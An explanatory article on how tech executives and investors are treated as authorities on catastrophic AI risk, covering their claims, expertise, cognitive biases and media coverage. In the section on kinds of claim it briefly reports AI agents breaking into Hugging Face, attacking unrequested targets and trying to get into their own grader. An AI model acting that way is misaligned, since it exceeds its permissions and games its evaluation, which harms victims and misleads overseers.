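# Technology executives and investors as perceived authorities on AI risk

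## Which executives and investors speak about AI risk, and what they claim

Founders, chief executives and investors of technology companies are among the people whom newspapers quote and governments consult most often about the dangers of artificial intelligence. The gravest danger, called catastrophic risk, is that AI causes mass death, a permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. Some of these leaders run companies that train the most capable AI models. Others sell the chips or provide the money, and a few made their names in other businesses and took up the subject later. They disagree with one another, and a quarrel in September 2026 shows why it matters who is speaking and exactly what they claim.

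On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. About a week later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Huang called the warnings irresponsible. He also supposed that the people issuing them had hidden motives, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

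Huang and Amodei could both turn out to be right. Huang's 0% estimate is for the world ending by a particular year, while Amodei's most concrete forecast was about the internet and money, with worse to follow if AI grew more powerful without guardrails. Huang also regards safety as a legitimate engineering concern. In August he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*), and in September Nvidia released software for keeping agents within their permissions (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). Amodei told readers to avoid "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), and he still thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Headlines such as Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) are a poor guide to positions like these.

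### The speakers

The table gives the training and the main financial interest of nine people who come up again and again in this debate.

| Person | Position | Training | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive, Anthropic | Doctorate in biophysics; AI researcher since 2014 | Founder's stake in Anthropic |
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder, Google DeepMind | Doctorate in cognitive neuroscience; shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry | Sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and works for its parent company |
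| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Left a computer science degree; ran the start-up investor Y Combinator | Told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no OpenAI equity; invests in other technology companies |
| Jensen Huang | Co-founder and chief executive, Nvidia | Master's degree in electrical engineering | Large shareholding in Nvidia |
| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI | Bachelor's degrees in physics and economics | Large stakes in those companies |
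| Bill Gates | Co-founder, Microsoft | Left Harvard without a degree | Fortune made in Microsoft shares |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | Computer science degree; co-wrote the early web browser Mosaic | His firm invests in AI companies |
| Vinod Khosla | Founder, Khosla Ventures | Degrees in engineering and business | His firm was an early backer of OpenAI |
| David Sacks | Co-founder, Craft Ventures; has advised President Trump on AI | Degrees in economics and law | His firm invests in technology companies |

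Amodei and Hassabis are lab heads, meaning chief executives of companies that train the most capable models, and both did research before they managed it. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he began as a biologist and was working on the risks of AI by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Someone with that background can interpret experimental results himself. Altman runs a comparable lab but has not had a research career. He is still well informed, since he sees unreleased models and can question the people who built them, but much of his knowledge of their inner workings is presumably secondhand.

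Musk and Gates became famous for work outside AI, although Musk now has his own AI lab. Huang knows AI hardware as well as anyone, and he sells it to the labs whose leaders he criticises. The investors see many companies from the outside, through pitches and board meetings, though Andreessen also once wrote influential software. Sacks is the only person in the table with a law degree, which is relevant to discussions of regulation.

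The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, drew a similar distinction when it collected signatures for its 2023 public warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*. It listed Hassabis and Amodei under "AI Scientists", and Altman and Gates under "Other Notable Figures".

### Five kinds of claim

A long statement by a technology leader usually mixes claims that need quite different evidence. Amodei's September essay contains five kinds of claim, and Huang's replies touch on most of them.

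Some claims describe **what present systems do**. Amodei pointed to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to get into the program that graded them. Lab heads are unusually well placed to make such claims because they see logs and test results that outsiders get late or never. Outsiders can still check some of what they say. The research organisation METR investigated the incident, and according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), some observers cautioned that people had switched off some of the guardrails beforehand.

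Claims about how fast AI systems will improve are harder to judge. Amodei wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Inside knowledge helps in assessing such claims, but it doesn't settle where the trend will go. Peter Slattery of MIT told ABC News that there was a lot of uncertainty about whether this feedback loop is feasible, and Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University argued that shortages of chips and data centres would hold the models back (ABC7 San Francisco, *What are the top threats posed by AI*, 2026). If Das is right, chip supply is an important input to the forecast, and Huang may know more about it than Amodei does.

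Neither of these establishes **how likely a catastrophe is**. Amodei reasoned that a swarm with greater capabilities and the same degree of misalignment (pursuit of goals its makers did not intend) could have done catastrophic damage. Estimating the probability of that would require knowing how alignment will develop, how well networks and hospitals withstand attack, how quickly people would notice, and what governments would do next. No single career covers all of these subjects, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to take a base rate. Huang's estimate of zero needs support on the same points as a high estimate does, and arguably more of it, because it leaves no room for error.

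Executives also make claims about **what a law would do**. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company, and he cites a reasonable precedent, the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Judging whether such supervisors prevent failures or gradually adopt the bank's view takes knowledge of institutions, and judging whether competitors may lawfully agree to limit their pace takes knowledge of competition law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. He can be among the best-informed people in the world on how Claude behaved in a recent test and still be no better qualified than any other well-read layperson to predict the effects of a statute. The same applies to Huang, an electrical engineer, who made a legal claim when he told CBS that existing law should come first and that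 the labs were really asking for relief from it.

The remaining claims concern **what society should value**. Huang wants governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" but not theoretical harm. Amodei holds that failing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, that building it too fast is reckless, and that society must have a say in how people use it. Facts are relevant to these claims, but neither a doctorate nor a stock-market valuation qualifies anyone to decide for others how much present benefit to give up for protection against an uncertain disaster.

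### Perceived authority and epistemic trespassing

People often treat technology leaders as authorities on all five kinds of claim at once. This perceived authority can exist with or without competence. It has three parts, and a leader can have one without the others: attention (being heard by the public), access (being consulted by decision-makers) and belief (being taken at one's word). Amodei's essay drew attention around the world in September, and Altman and Musk responded favourably, yet President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX". Huang had access to Trump, who, Hong recounts, telephoned him in the middle of a presentation to say much the same thing. Neither episode shows whether the public believed Amodei or Huang.

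*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) defines epistemic trespassers as thinkers who are competent to judge well in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack that competence. Competence requires having both enough of the field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it well.

Ballantyne's leading example is Linus Pauling, the chemist and double Nobel laureate who promoted huge doses of vitamin C against cancer and the common cold. Trials did not support his claims, and vitamin manufacturers helped fund his campaign. Ballantyne was writing about scholars, and applying his definition to executives stretches it a little, since much of their competence lies in running a company rather than in a field of study, but it still fits well enough. He observed that many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a good answer draws on evidence or skills from several fields, and that experts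 who tackle them often lack some of what they need. The probability of an AI catastrophe is such a question, so a machine-learning professor who states it with confidence may be trespassing too. Ballantyne accepted that people may investigate questions outside their competence, even when they should not hold confident opinions on them. By that standard, Amodei's "it's my worry that" is easier to defend than Huang's "0%".

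### Goldman's five tests

A layperson who hears two such people disagree cannot redo their analysis. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether someone in this position can still have good reason to trust one side over the other. He separated real experts, who hold a substantial body of truths about a subject and can use it to answer new questions, from "reputational" experts, whom many people merely believe to be experts. He then listed five sources of evidence:

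1. the arguments that each side gives for its own view and against its rival's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by people able to judge expertise, including formal credentials;
4. each side's interests and biases;
5. each side's track record.

Arguments are of limited help to listeners because many of the premises are what Goldman called esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can check them. Anyone can read that agents broke into Hugging Face, but hardly anyone can check whether a stronger swarm could hold the whole internet. Listeners can still watch how speakers respond to each other. If one speaker keeps answering the other's points and never gets an answer to his own, that is some evidence of greater expertise, although Goldman cautioned that quickness and polish, which chief executives practice a good deal, can mislead. Huang's September remarks do rather badly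 by this test, because he mostly attacked the motives of the people warning about AI and did not address the mechanism they described. He did offer one real argument, that cars became safer as they advanced, but it leaves open whether anyone would have the chance to learn from AI's worst accident.

Agreement is stronger evidence when people have reached their views separately. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them add nothing to his credibility. Amodei, Altman and Musk don't follow anyone in this way, but Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI with others, Amodei worked there for years, and all three were reacting to the same few incidents. Their agreement is therefore some evidence, but weaker than agreement among three strangers would be.

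On Goldman's account, credentials show that established experts once certified a person's grasp of their field's methods and basic facts, so a doctorate in biophysics doesn't certify any knowledge of competition law. Executives on both sides of the debate also have financial interests. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row, while Nvidia sells more chips the faster everyone builds AI. A listener who discounts what one company's executive says because of his interests has to do the same for the other's.

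Track records can be very informative when predictions can be checked. Forecasts of AI progress can be checked within months or years, but if a forecast that humanity will survive were wrong, nobody would be alive to record the error.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, grants that laypeople cannot settle the issue for themselves but doubts that judging the experts will reliably give them a better justified opinion. This doubt is strongest for claims about the probability of catastrophe, where the arguments are hard for laypeople to assess and track records are limited. It is much weaker for claims about present systems, since independent investigators can publish what they find.

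### How positions have divided since 2014

Alan Turing predicted as early as 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later. Musk, an early and outspoken voice among technology leaders, posted in 2014 that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Other executives disagreed. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook answered "more hysterical", and in 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped.

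The warnings reached a much wider public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The statement's claim about priorities rests on an assumption about how likely extinction is, but it gives no probability. People who put the risk at one per cent and people who put it at fifty could therefore both sign in good conscience, which probably helped to gather so many names.

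The list of signatures also shows a split in the industry. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed, and so did Gates, who by then had no formal role at the company. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, noted the absence of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and the trade publication CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *Wired* the next month that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. The heads of specialised AI labs tended to warn of the danger, while most chief executives of the largest technology companies played it down or avoided the subject. Sundar Pichai of Google was a partial exception, conceding on American television in April 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

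Investors have never shared a single position on AI risk. In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity as a category error. The following year Khosla, an OpenAI investor, asked him on social media whether he would also have given away the designs of the Manhattan Project. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit.

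Statements from 2026 mostly fit the older pattern. In July, Huang called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense". Over the summer, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In September, Amodei published his essay, Altman conceded that AI could go "very badly", and Musk referred back to his 2014 post. Musk, who warns about AI risk, fits both descriptions because he runs an AI lab and some of the world's largest companies. Zuckerberg, Bezos and Nadella made their remarks before AI agents could carry out such break-ins, so those remarks are weaker evidence of what they think now.

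Altman's stated views have changed the most. In 2015 he described AI as a threat to humanity's existence. In late 2023 he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only drawback he named was disruption to jobs. Two years later he asked companies to coordinate on safety without waiting for legislation, and said that AI development should go "slower than it otherwise could be".

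## Why success in business is taken as a sign of good judgment

Few of the people who hear Jensen Huang or Sam Altman talk about AI can check what they say, but anyone can see that both men run enormous companies. An observer who concludes from this that either man knows what AI will do makes several inferences, usually without noticing. The observer infers from the company's growth that its leader made good decisions, and from those decisions that he has good judgment in general. The observer then assumes that this judgment extends to AI and concludes that what he says about it is probably true.

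Each of these inferences is plausible but uncertain, and the uncertainty adds up. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Liu and De Rond, 2016) reviews research on luck in management and describes a common mental shortcut in which people replace a hard question (how skilled is this executive?) with an easier one (how well has this executive performed?). Someone who relies on a successful executive's view of AI risk makes a second replacement, treating skill as an executive as evidence of good judgment about AI risk.

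### Prestige bias

Prestige bias is the tendency to copy or defer to people whom others visibly respect, even on matters unrelated to what earned them that respect. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) gives the best-known explanation. A skill such as hunting takes years to work out alone and much less time to copy, so on this theory natural selection favoured learners who could tell which people were most successful and imitate them. A good hunter has no particular reason to put up with learners, so they offer him flattery and deference in return for his company. A newcomer who knows nothing about hunting can then save even more effort by looking at whom everybody else defers to.

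Copying spreads beyond the skill itself because a learner often can't tell what makes a hunter successful. It might be the shape of his arrows, his habit of getting up early, or something he eats. Copying all of these takes little effort and probably includes the real cause, so copying broadly can work better than copying selectively.

Copying successful people works less well when what is copied is a founder's opinions about human extinction. Those opinions mostly played no part in building the company, so adopting them doesn't reproduce what caused the success. A hunter who copies a bad arrow also soon finds out, whereas someone who adopts a billionaire's view of AI catastrophe may never learn whether it was a good one. Newcomers can decide whom to copy by watching whom others defer to, but this only works if some of those others have judged the person's competence for themselves.

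### The halo effect

Prestige bias concerns whom people copy, while the halo effect concerns how they judge a person. A favourable overall impression, or one impressive trait, raises their estimate of the person's other traits. Nisbett and Wilson tested this in *The Halo Effect* (1977) with 118 students at the University of Michigan. The students watched a seven-minute interview with a Belgian instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and the other half saw him play a cold teacher who set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. On an eight-point scale of liking, the warm version averaged 5.48 and the cold one 3.18.

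The students also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most of those who had seen the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most of those who had seen the cold version found it irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, and the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating. To check whether he had looked different in the two versions, perhaps by smiling more when he was being warm, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. Most of the original students denied that liking or disliking him had affected their ratings. Those who had seen the cold version tended to believe instead that his irritating features had made them dislike him.

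The experiment was about warmth, which is different from wealth. But it was a hard test in one respect, because the students could see the man's face and hear his accent for themselves. People can't observe a founder's judgment about AI risk that directly, so their overall impression of the founder has more room to influence how they rate it.

A 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson also discussed, is closer to the case of an executive's essay. Male students rated an essay higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was fairly poor. If fame works the way looks did in that experiment, readers will be most generous to famous people's weakest arguments, and reading the arguments for themselves will only partly protect them from this bias.

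Phil Rosenzweig, a professor at the Swiss business school IMD, found a similar pattern in judgments of managers. In a 2007 book that is also called *The Halo Effect*, he compared what journalists wrote about the network equipment maker Cisco before and after its share price collapsed. While the shares were rising, they admired its chief executive, John Chambers, for his attention to customers and his skill at buying other companies. After the fall they criticised Cisco on the same points, although Rosenzweig saw little sign that the company had changed much. As Liu and De Rond put it, executives become heroes or villains depending on whether their decisions succeed, even when the decisions are identical. Praise in a magazine profile is therefore weak evidence of a founder's judgment, because much of it may be inferred from the company's results.

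### How much skill a great success indicates

Success is some evidence of skill even to an observer without these biases, but a company's fate also depends on timing, rivals' mistakes and whom the founder happened to meet. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 founders are highly skilled, and that 2% of them succeed hugely, compared with 0.5% of the rest. That makes 20 great successes among the highly skilled and 45 among the other 9,000. An observer who learns that a founder succeeded hugely should then raise his estimate of the chance that the founder is highly skilled from 10% to 31% (20 of 65).

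These figures are invented, but the structure is realistic. Knowing that a founder succeeded hugely triples the probability that the founder is highly skilled, from 10% to 31%. More than two thirds of the winners are still less skilled, because there were nine times as many less skilled founders at the start. The most important number is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is four (2% divided by 0.5%). If only 0.1% of the less skilled founders succeeded hugely, the ratio would be twenty and the highly skilled would make up 69% of the winners. If 1% did, the ratio would be two and the highly skilled would make up 18%.

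The same example shows why failure is weak evidence of low skill. Of the 9,935 founders who did not succeed hugely, 980 (9.9%) are highly skilled, almost the same share as among all founders. This group has 49 times as many highly skilled people as the winners do, but hardly anyone asks them about AI.

Several of the best-known technology leaders, Elon Musk above all, have succeeded more than once. A second success is weaker evidence of skill than the first, because someone who has already made a fortune can raise money and hire good engineers far more easily, whatever his skill. If these advantages cut the likelihood ratio of the second success from four to two, the share of highly skilled people would rise from 31% among those with one success to 47% among those with two. It would rise to 64% if the second success were independent of the first and equally informative.

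Nobody has measured how closely ability tracks success among technology founders. The nearest large datasets compare men's pay with their cognitive test scores at conscription, and their results conflict. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) examined 59,000 Swedish men. Ability rose with pay overall, but above about €60,000 a year it levelled off at one standard deviation above average, a level higher than that of about 84% of people. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay. The paper concluded, in a passage quoted by Fortune, that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability".

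In a preliminary note, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the Swedish study with Finnish conscripts. Unlike the Swedish study, it found no plateau: average ability kept rising up to the top percentile of earners, and rose faster near the top. Terviö could not explain why two such similar countries differed. But only 29% of Finland's top percentile had scored in the highest of the test's nine bands. Top earners in both countries were clearly brighter than average, but many were not exceptional. The University of Amsterdam (2023) noted that the Swedish work covered only men and only cognitive skills. Most people with a salary in the top percentile have never founded anything, and a test taken at the start of military service doesn't measure judgment in middle age.

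### Why the biggest winners may be less skilled than the runners-up

In the example of the 10,000 founders, more success always means more expected skill. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in 2012 that this pattern can fail among the most successful people. Time's *Brilliant* column reported that in their model of a game with many rounds, the most skilled players ended up in a second tier, where performance was reliably competent. The biggest winners were often people who had been lucky early on or had taken big risks that paid off.

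Liu and Tsay (2023) explain in *A normative theory of luck* that results depend on both merit and reinforcement, the degree to which early success brings more success. If people differ more in reinforcement than in merit, the most extreme results will come mainly from those with the strongest reinforcement, for whom early luck can outweigh merit.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 founders work in markets where customers choose whatever other customers have already chosen, as they tend to with social networks. In these markets, 5% of founders build a giant company, whether or not they are highly skilled. That produces 50 giants, of which highly skilled founders run five, or 10%. The other 9,000 founders work in steadier markets where nobody builds a giant, but 20% of the highly skilled and 2% of the rest build a solid large firm. That produces 180 firms with highly skilled founders and 162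 without. The founder of a large firm therefore has a 53% chance of being highly skilled, compared with 10% for the founder of a giant. Denrell and Liu's model is less extreme, since merit has some effect in every market, but it produces the reversal in the same way.

Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 pop music acts in the American Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single, so a label that wanted a good follow-up would have done better to sign one of them than an act from the top 20.

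The 2012 result, however, holds only under particular conditions. Liu and Tsay also illustrated it with the Swedish pay data, but the Finnish data now make that illustration doubtful. The outcome also changes when everyone faces equally strong reinforcement. *When reinforcing processes generate an outcome-quality dip* (Denrell and Liu, 2021) showed that moderately popular products can then be worse than less popular ones. In Liu and Tsay's simulation of that case, the most successful items were again the best. So the 2012 result may well apply when one compares the founder of a social network with the founder of a machine-tool company, and fail when one compares the founders of two rival social networks. It gives reason to doubt that the richest technology leaders have the best judgment, but it doesn't establish that they have worse judgment than the merely rich.

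### Forecasters who were right about something extreme

Many technology leaders owe their reputation to a bold prediction. Jensen Huang developed chips for general computing years before AI made them valuable, and Elon Musk warned about AI in 2014, when few executives did. It seems natural to listen more closely to people who foresaw what others missed. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment, based on a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal.

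They reason that extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the information will seldom predict one. Forecasters who overreact to what they have just seen predict them often and are sometimes right. Suppose each forecaster sees a signal that is half truth and half noise. The careful forecaster halves the signal to allow for the noise, while the excitable one uses it unadjusted. Call an outcome extreme if it is more than two standard deviations above average. In 10,000 forecasts, the excitable forecaster will predict about 786 extreme outcomes and be right about 145 of them. The careful one will predict about 23 and be right about 14. Anyone who counts only the correct predictions will think the excitable forecaster is about ten times as good, although his average squared error is twice as large.

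Denrell and Fang examined three years of newspaper data on economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reported that the analyst with the most correct extreme predictions (six) had the worst overall accuracy. This analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low, after visiting a Californian manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

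Denrell also said that bold successful predictions don't signal competence at all, and he applied this to entrepreneurs who became very successful with one idea. That goes further than the evidence. The 41.5% figure is one person's record, and a critic on the blog Daily Speculations objected that the data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the measure of accuracy was unusual. In the example with the two forecasters, the careful one's extreme predictions are right about 60% of the time, so a bold prediction from such a person deserves attention. One correct bold prediction can't show which kind of forecaster someone is. That requires looking up their incorrect predictions, which magazine profiles rarely list.

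Successful people are also prone to mistaking their own luck for skill. In an experiment described by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, people who happened to guess random events correctly tended to credit their own skill and believe they could help others repeat their success. A founder who speaks very confidently about AI may therefore be sincere, but that confidence may still come partly from luck.

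### From business skill to judgment about AI risk

Even a founder whose business skill is beyond doubt may not be good at judging AI risk. How well one skill predicts another depends on their correlation, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they go together perfectly. A founder who is two standard deviations above average in business skill is better at business than about 98% of founders. If business skill has a correlation of 0.2 with judgment about AI risk, the best guess is that this founder's judgment is 0.4 standard deviations above average (0.2 times 2), or better than about 66% of founders. Roughly one in three founders with this level of business skill would be below average at judging AI risk.

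An observer who knows only that someone built a giant company should expect less than that, since he can't be sure of the business skill either. In the first example, 31% of the winners came from the top tenth of founders by business skill. If that skill follows a bell curve, the 65 winners average about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.2 between business skill and judgment about AI risk, their judgment would average 0.08 standard deviations above the mean, which is practically average. A correlation of 0.6 would raise that to 0.24, which would still justify far less deference than such people usually receive.

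Using a single correlation is a simplification, because "AI risk" covers many different claims. Huang doesn't need to transfer his judgment from another field to talk about the supply of chips, which is his business. For predicting what a statute would do, a correlation of 0.2 may be too high. The calculation also matters much less for someone like Dario Amodei or Demis Hassabis, whose research is more direct evidence of competence on some of these questions than the size of their companies is.

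### What success is still worth

Business success is still some evidence of good judgment, and it would be a mistake to ignore it altogether. Building a large technology company takes intelligence, persistence and usually the ability to tell which inventions will work. Those qualities must be of some use in thinking about AI. Liu and Tsay accept that copying successful people can be beneficial on balance, since the most successful may be both luckier and better than others. Even in the invented example, success tripled the probability of high skill. A listener who knew nothing else about two strangers would be right to give slightly more weight to the views of the one who had built Microsoft.

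Some kinds of success also deserve more weight than others. One is success that lasts. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky* reports that, of more than 25,000 companies studied over 45 years, fewer than 350 had results that differed clearly from chance. A company typically needed at least ten years in the top tenth to stand out. Another is success after early failure, which is examined in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022). Failure usually makes the next attempt harder, so someone who recovers from it has had less help from accumulated advantage. For instance, SpaceX's first three rocket launches failed, so Musk's later success there is better evidence of ability than an unbroken run of good fortune would have been.

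Business success is a reason to hear founders out, and perhaps to start with a slightly favourable view of their general ability. It doesn't justify preferring their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to that of somebody who has studied the question. Success is also an indirect sign of qualities that listeners can often observe more directly. Once they know a founder's training, arguments and past forecasts, the size of the company is little further evidence of good judgment.

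Researchers could test whether business skill carries over to judgment about AI. They would need a few hundred founders, including many who failed, because a sample of famous winners would leave out most of the variation in skill. They would have to measure business skill by something other than the company's final value, for example by asking investors and colleagues to rate decisions before the results are known. The founders would then give probabilities for questions about AI that resolve within a year or two, such as whether a model will pass a particular test or whether a particular kind of security incident will occur. AI researchers, experienced forecasters and well-read laypeople would answer the same questions. About 200 founders would give a good chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.2 from zero.

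Forecasting tournaments have shown that this kind of accuracy can be measured. In the tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran for an American intelligence research agency, forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) reported that about 70% of the best group, the "superforecasters", kept that status in the second year. If luck had decided the rankings, hardly any would have. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the researchers also checked which traits and habits were associated with accuracy, and they could fairly easily add business success to such a list. The result would apply most directly to forecasts of AI progress and of smaller incidents. It would apply to estimates of the probability of human extinction only if people who are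 good at the first kind of question are also good at the second.

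## How news media and online platforms carry their statements further than researchers'

People can defer only to someone whose views reach them, and most people learn what Sam Altman or Jensen Huang thinks from the news or social media. Several research groups have counted whom journalists quote about AI and found that they often quote people from the industry. Most of these counts cover AI news as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence of whom the public hears on catastrophic risk.

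### Whom journalists quote

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, which was nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of the articles. The Reuters Institute's announcement of the results, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, gave the 33% as a share of articles, but Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* later described it as a share of "unique sources". If that means each person was counted once, however often journalists quoted them, the figure understates how much readers heard from the people quoted most.

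The New York Times relied on industry even more. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, sampled its AI articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people they quoted worked in commercial technology. Barakat's fuller account, *Selective Perspectives*, puts civil-society organisations at 6% and reports that the newspaper covered Musk and Altman frequently. These figures don't show that industry's share doubled after 2018, because the two studies looked at different countries and counted different things. Three months is also a short period, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman during it would have drawn coverage from any newspaper.

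The largest recent count comes from CARMA, which monitors media coverage for public relations departments. It analysed 12,000 articles that 500 outlets in 37 markets published in 2025. According to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, chief executives accounted for 43% of the leading groups of commentators. Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27%, Huang 13% and Dario Amodei 4%. It is uncertain what the 43% measures, because the trade publication Marketing-Interactive described it as the chief executives' share in promoting AI's benefits, with academics at 26% and regulators at 20%. Marketing-Interactive attributed most of the fear to creators, charities and trade unions.

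In CARMA's count for 2026, chief executives made up almost half of all commentators. Anthropic's share of company coverage rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026. Marketing-Interactive reported that CARMA attributed the rise to the company's public clashes with the US government over military AI and export controls. Amodei had already been warning about AI for years, but the clashes seem to have raised his company's visibility more than those warnings had. The count ended before his September 2026 essay, so it does not measure any effect the essay had.

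### The few researchers who do get through

Journalists quote researchers too, but mostly the same ones. For the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), Brennen and colleagues searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The ten most mentioned people received 77% of all mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of the 300 had no mentions at all. How often other academics had cited a person's work had no detectable relation to how often that person appeared in the news.

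The 49 academics with an industry affiliation made up 16% of the list but received 64.8% of the mentions, about nine times as many per person as the others. A statistical model that controlled for career length, gender and other factors gave much higher ratios, 35 in Britain and 21 in the United States, but with wide uncertainty. Brennen and colleagues pointed out that fame may lead to industry ties rather than result from them, since technology companies like to hire academics who are already famous.

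A Canadian study shows how prominent a researcher can become. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) described an analysis of Canadian newspapers from 2012 to 2021 that found Yoshua Bengio's name nearly 500 times in 344 articles. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often. The newspapers also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton often. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the most cited critic of AI, had 71 mentions. Bengio and Hinton both built their careers in Canada, so newspapers elsewhere may have quoted them less.

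These figures are the best evidence against the idea that executives keep researchers from being heard. Dandurand and colleagues interpreted them differently. They counted the famous computer scientists as part of the industry's network because many had companies or funding that depended on enthusiasm for AI. That was a fair description of the period they studied, but Bengio signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and both he and Hinton signed the extinction statement two months later. They were already famous when they began to warn the public, and journalists kept calling them. A less famous professor with the same worries and an equally good argument would have had much more trouble getting reporters' attention.

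### Business news and news about danger

Executives are the natural sources for much of this coverage. In the British study, nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, and a reporter writing about a new phone has to talk to the company that makes it. American television follows a similar pattern. The GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* found that business channels mentioned OpenAI and Altman more than general news channels did. Cable coverage peaked when OpenAI's board briefly forced Altman out.

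A high share of industry sources in business stories like these does not show misplaced deference. The concern is that such coverage makes executives familiar to journalists, who then turn to them for comment on extinction or legislation. There is less evidence that journalists do this than that business coverage makes executives familiar.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022. Of these, 155 cited someone from a company and 134 cited an expert with no company ties, a much smaller gap than the other studies suggest. Eight cited an activist. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, so before ChatGPT there was little coverage of catastrophic risk for executives to dominate.

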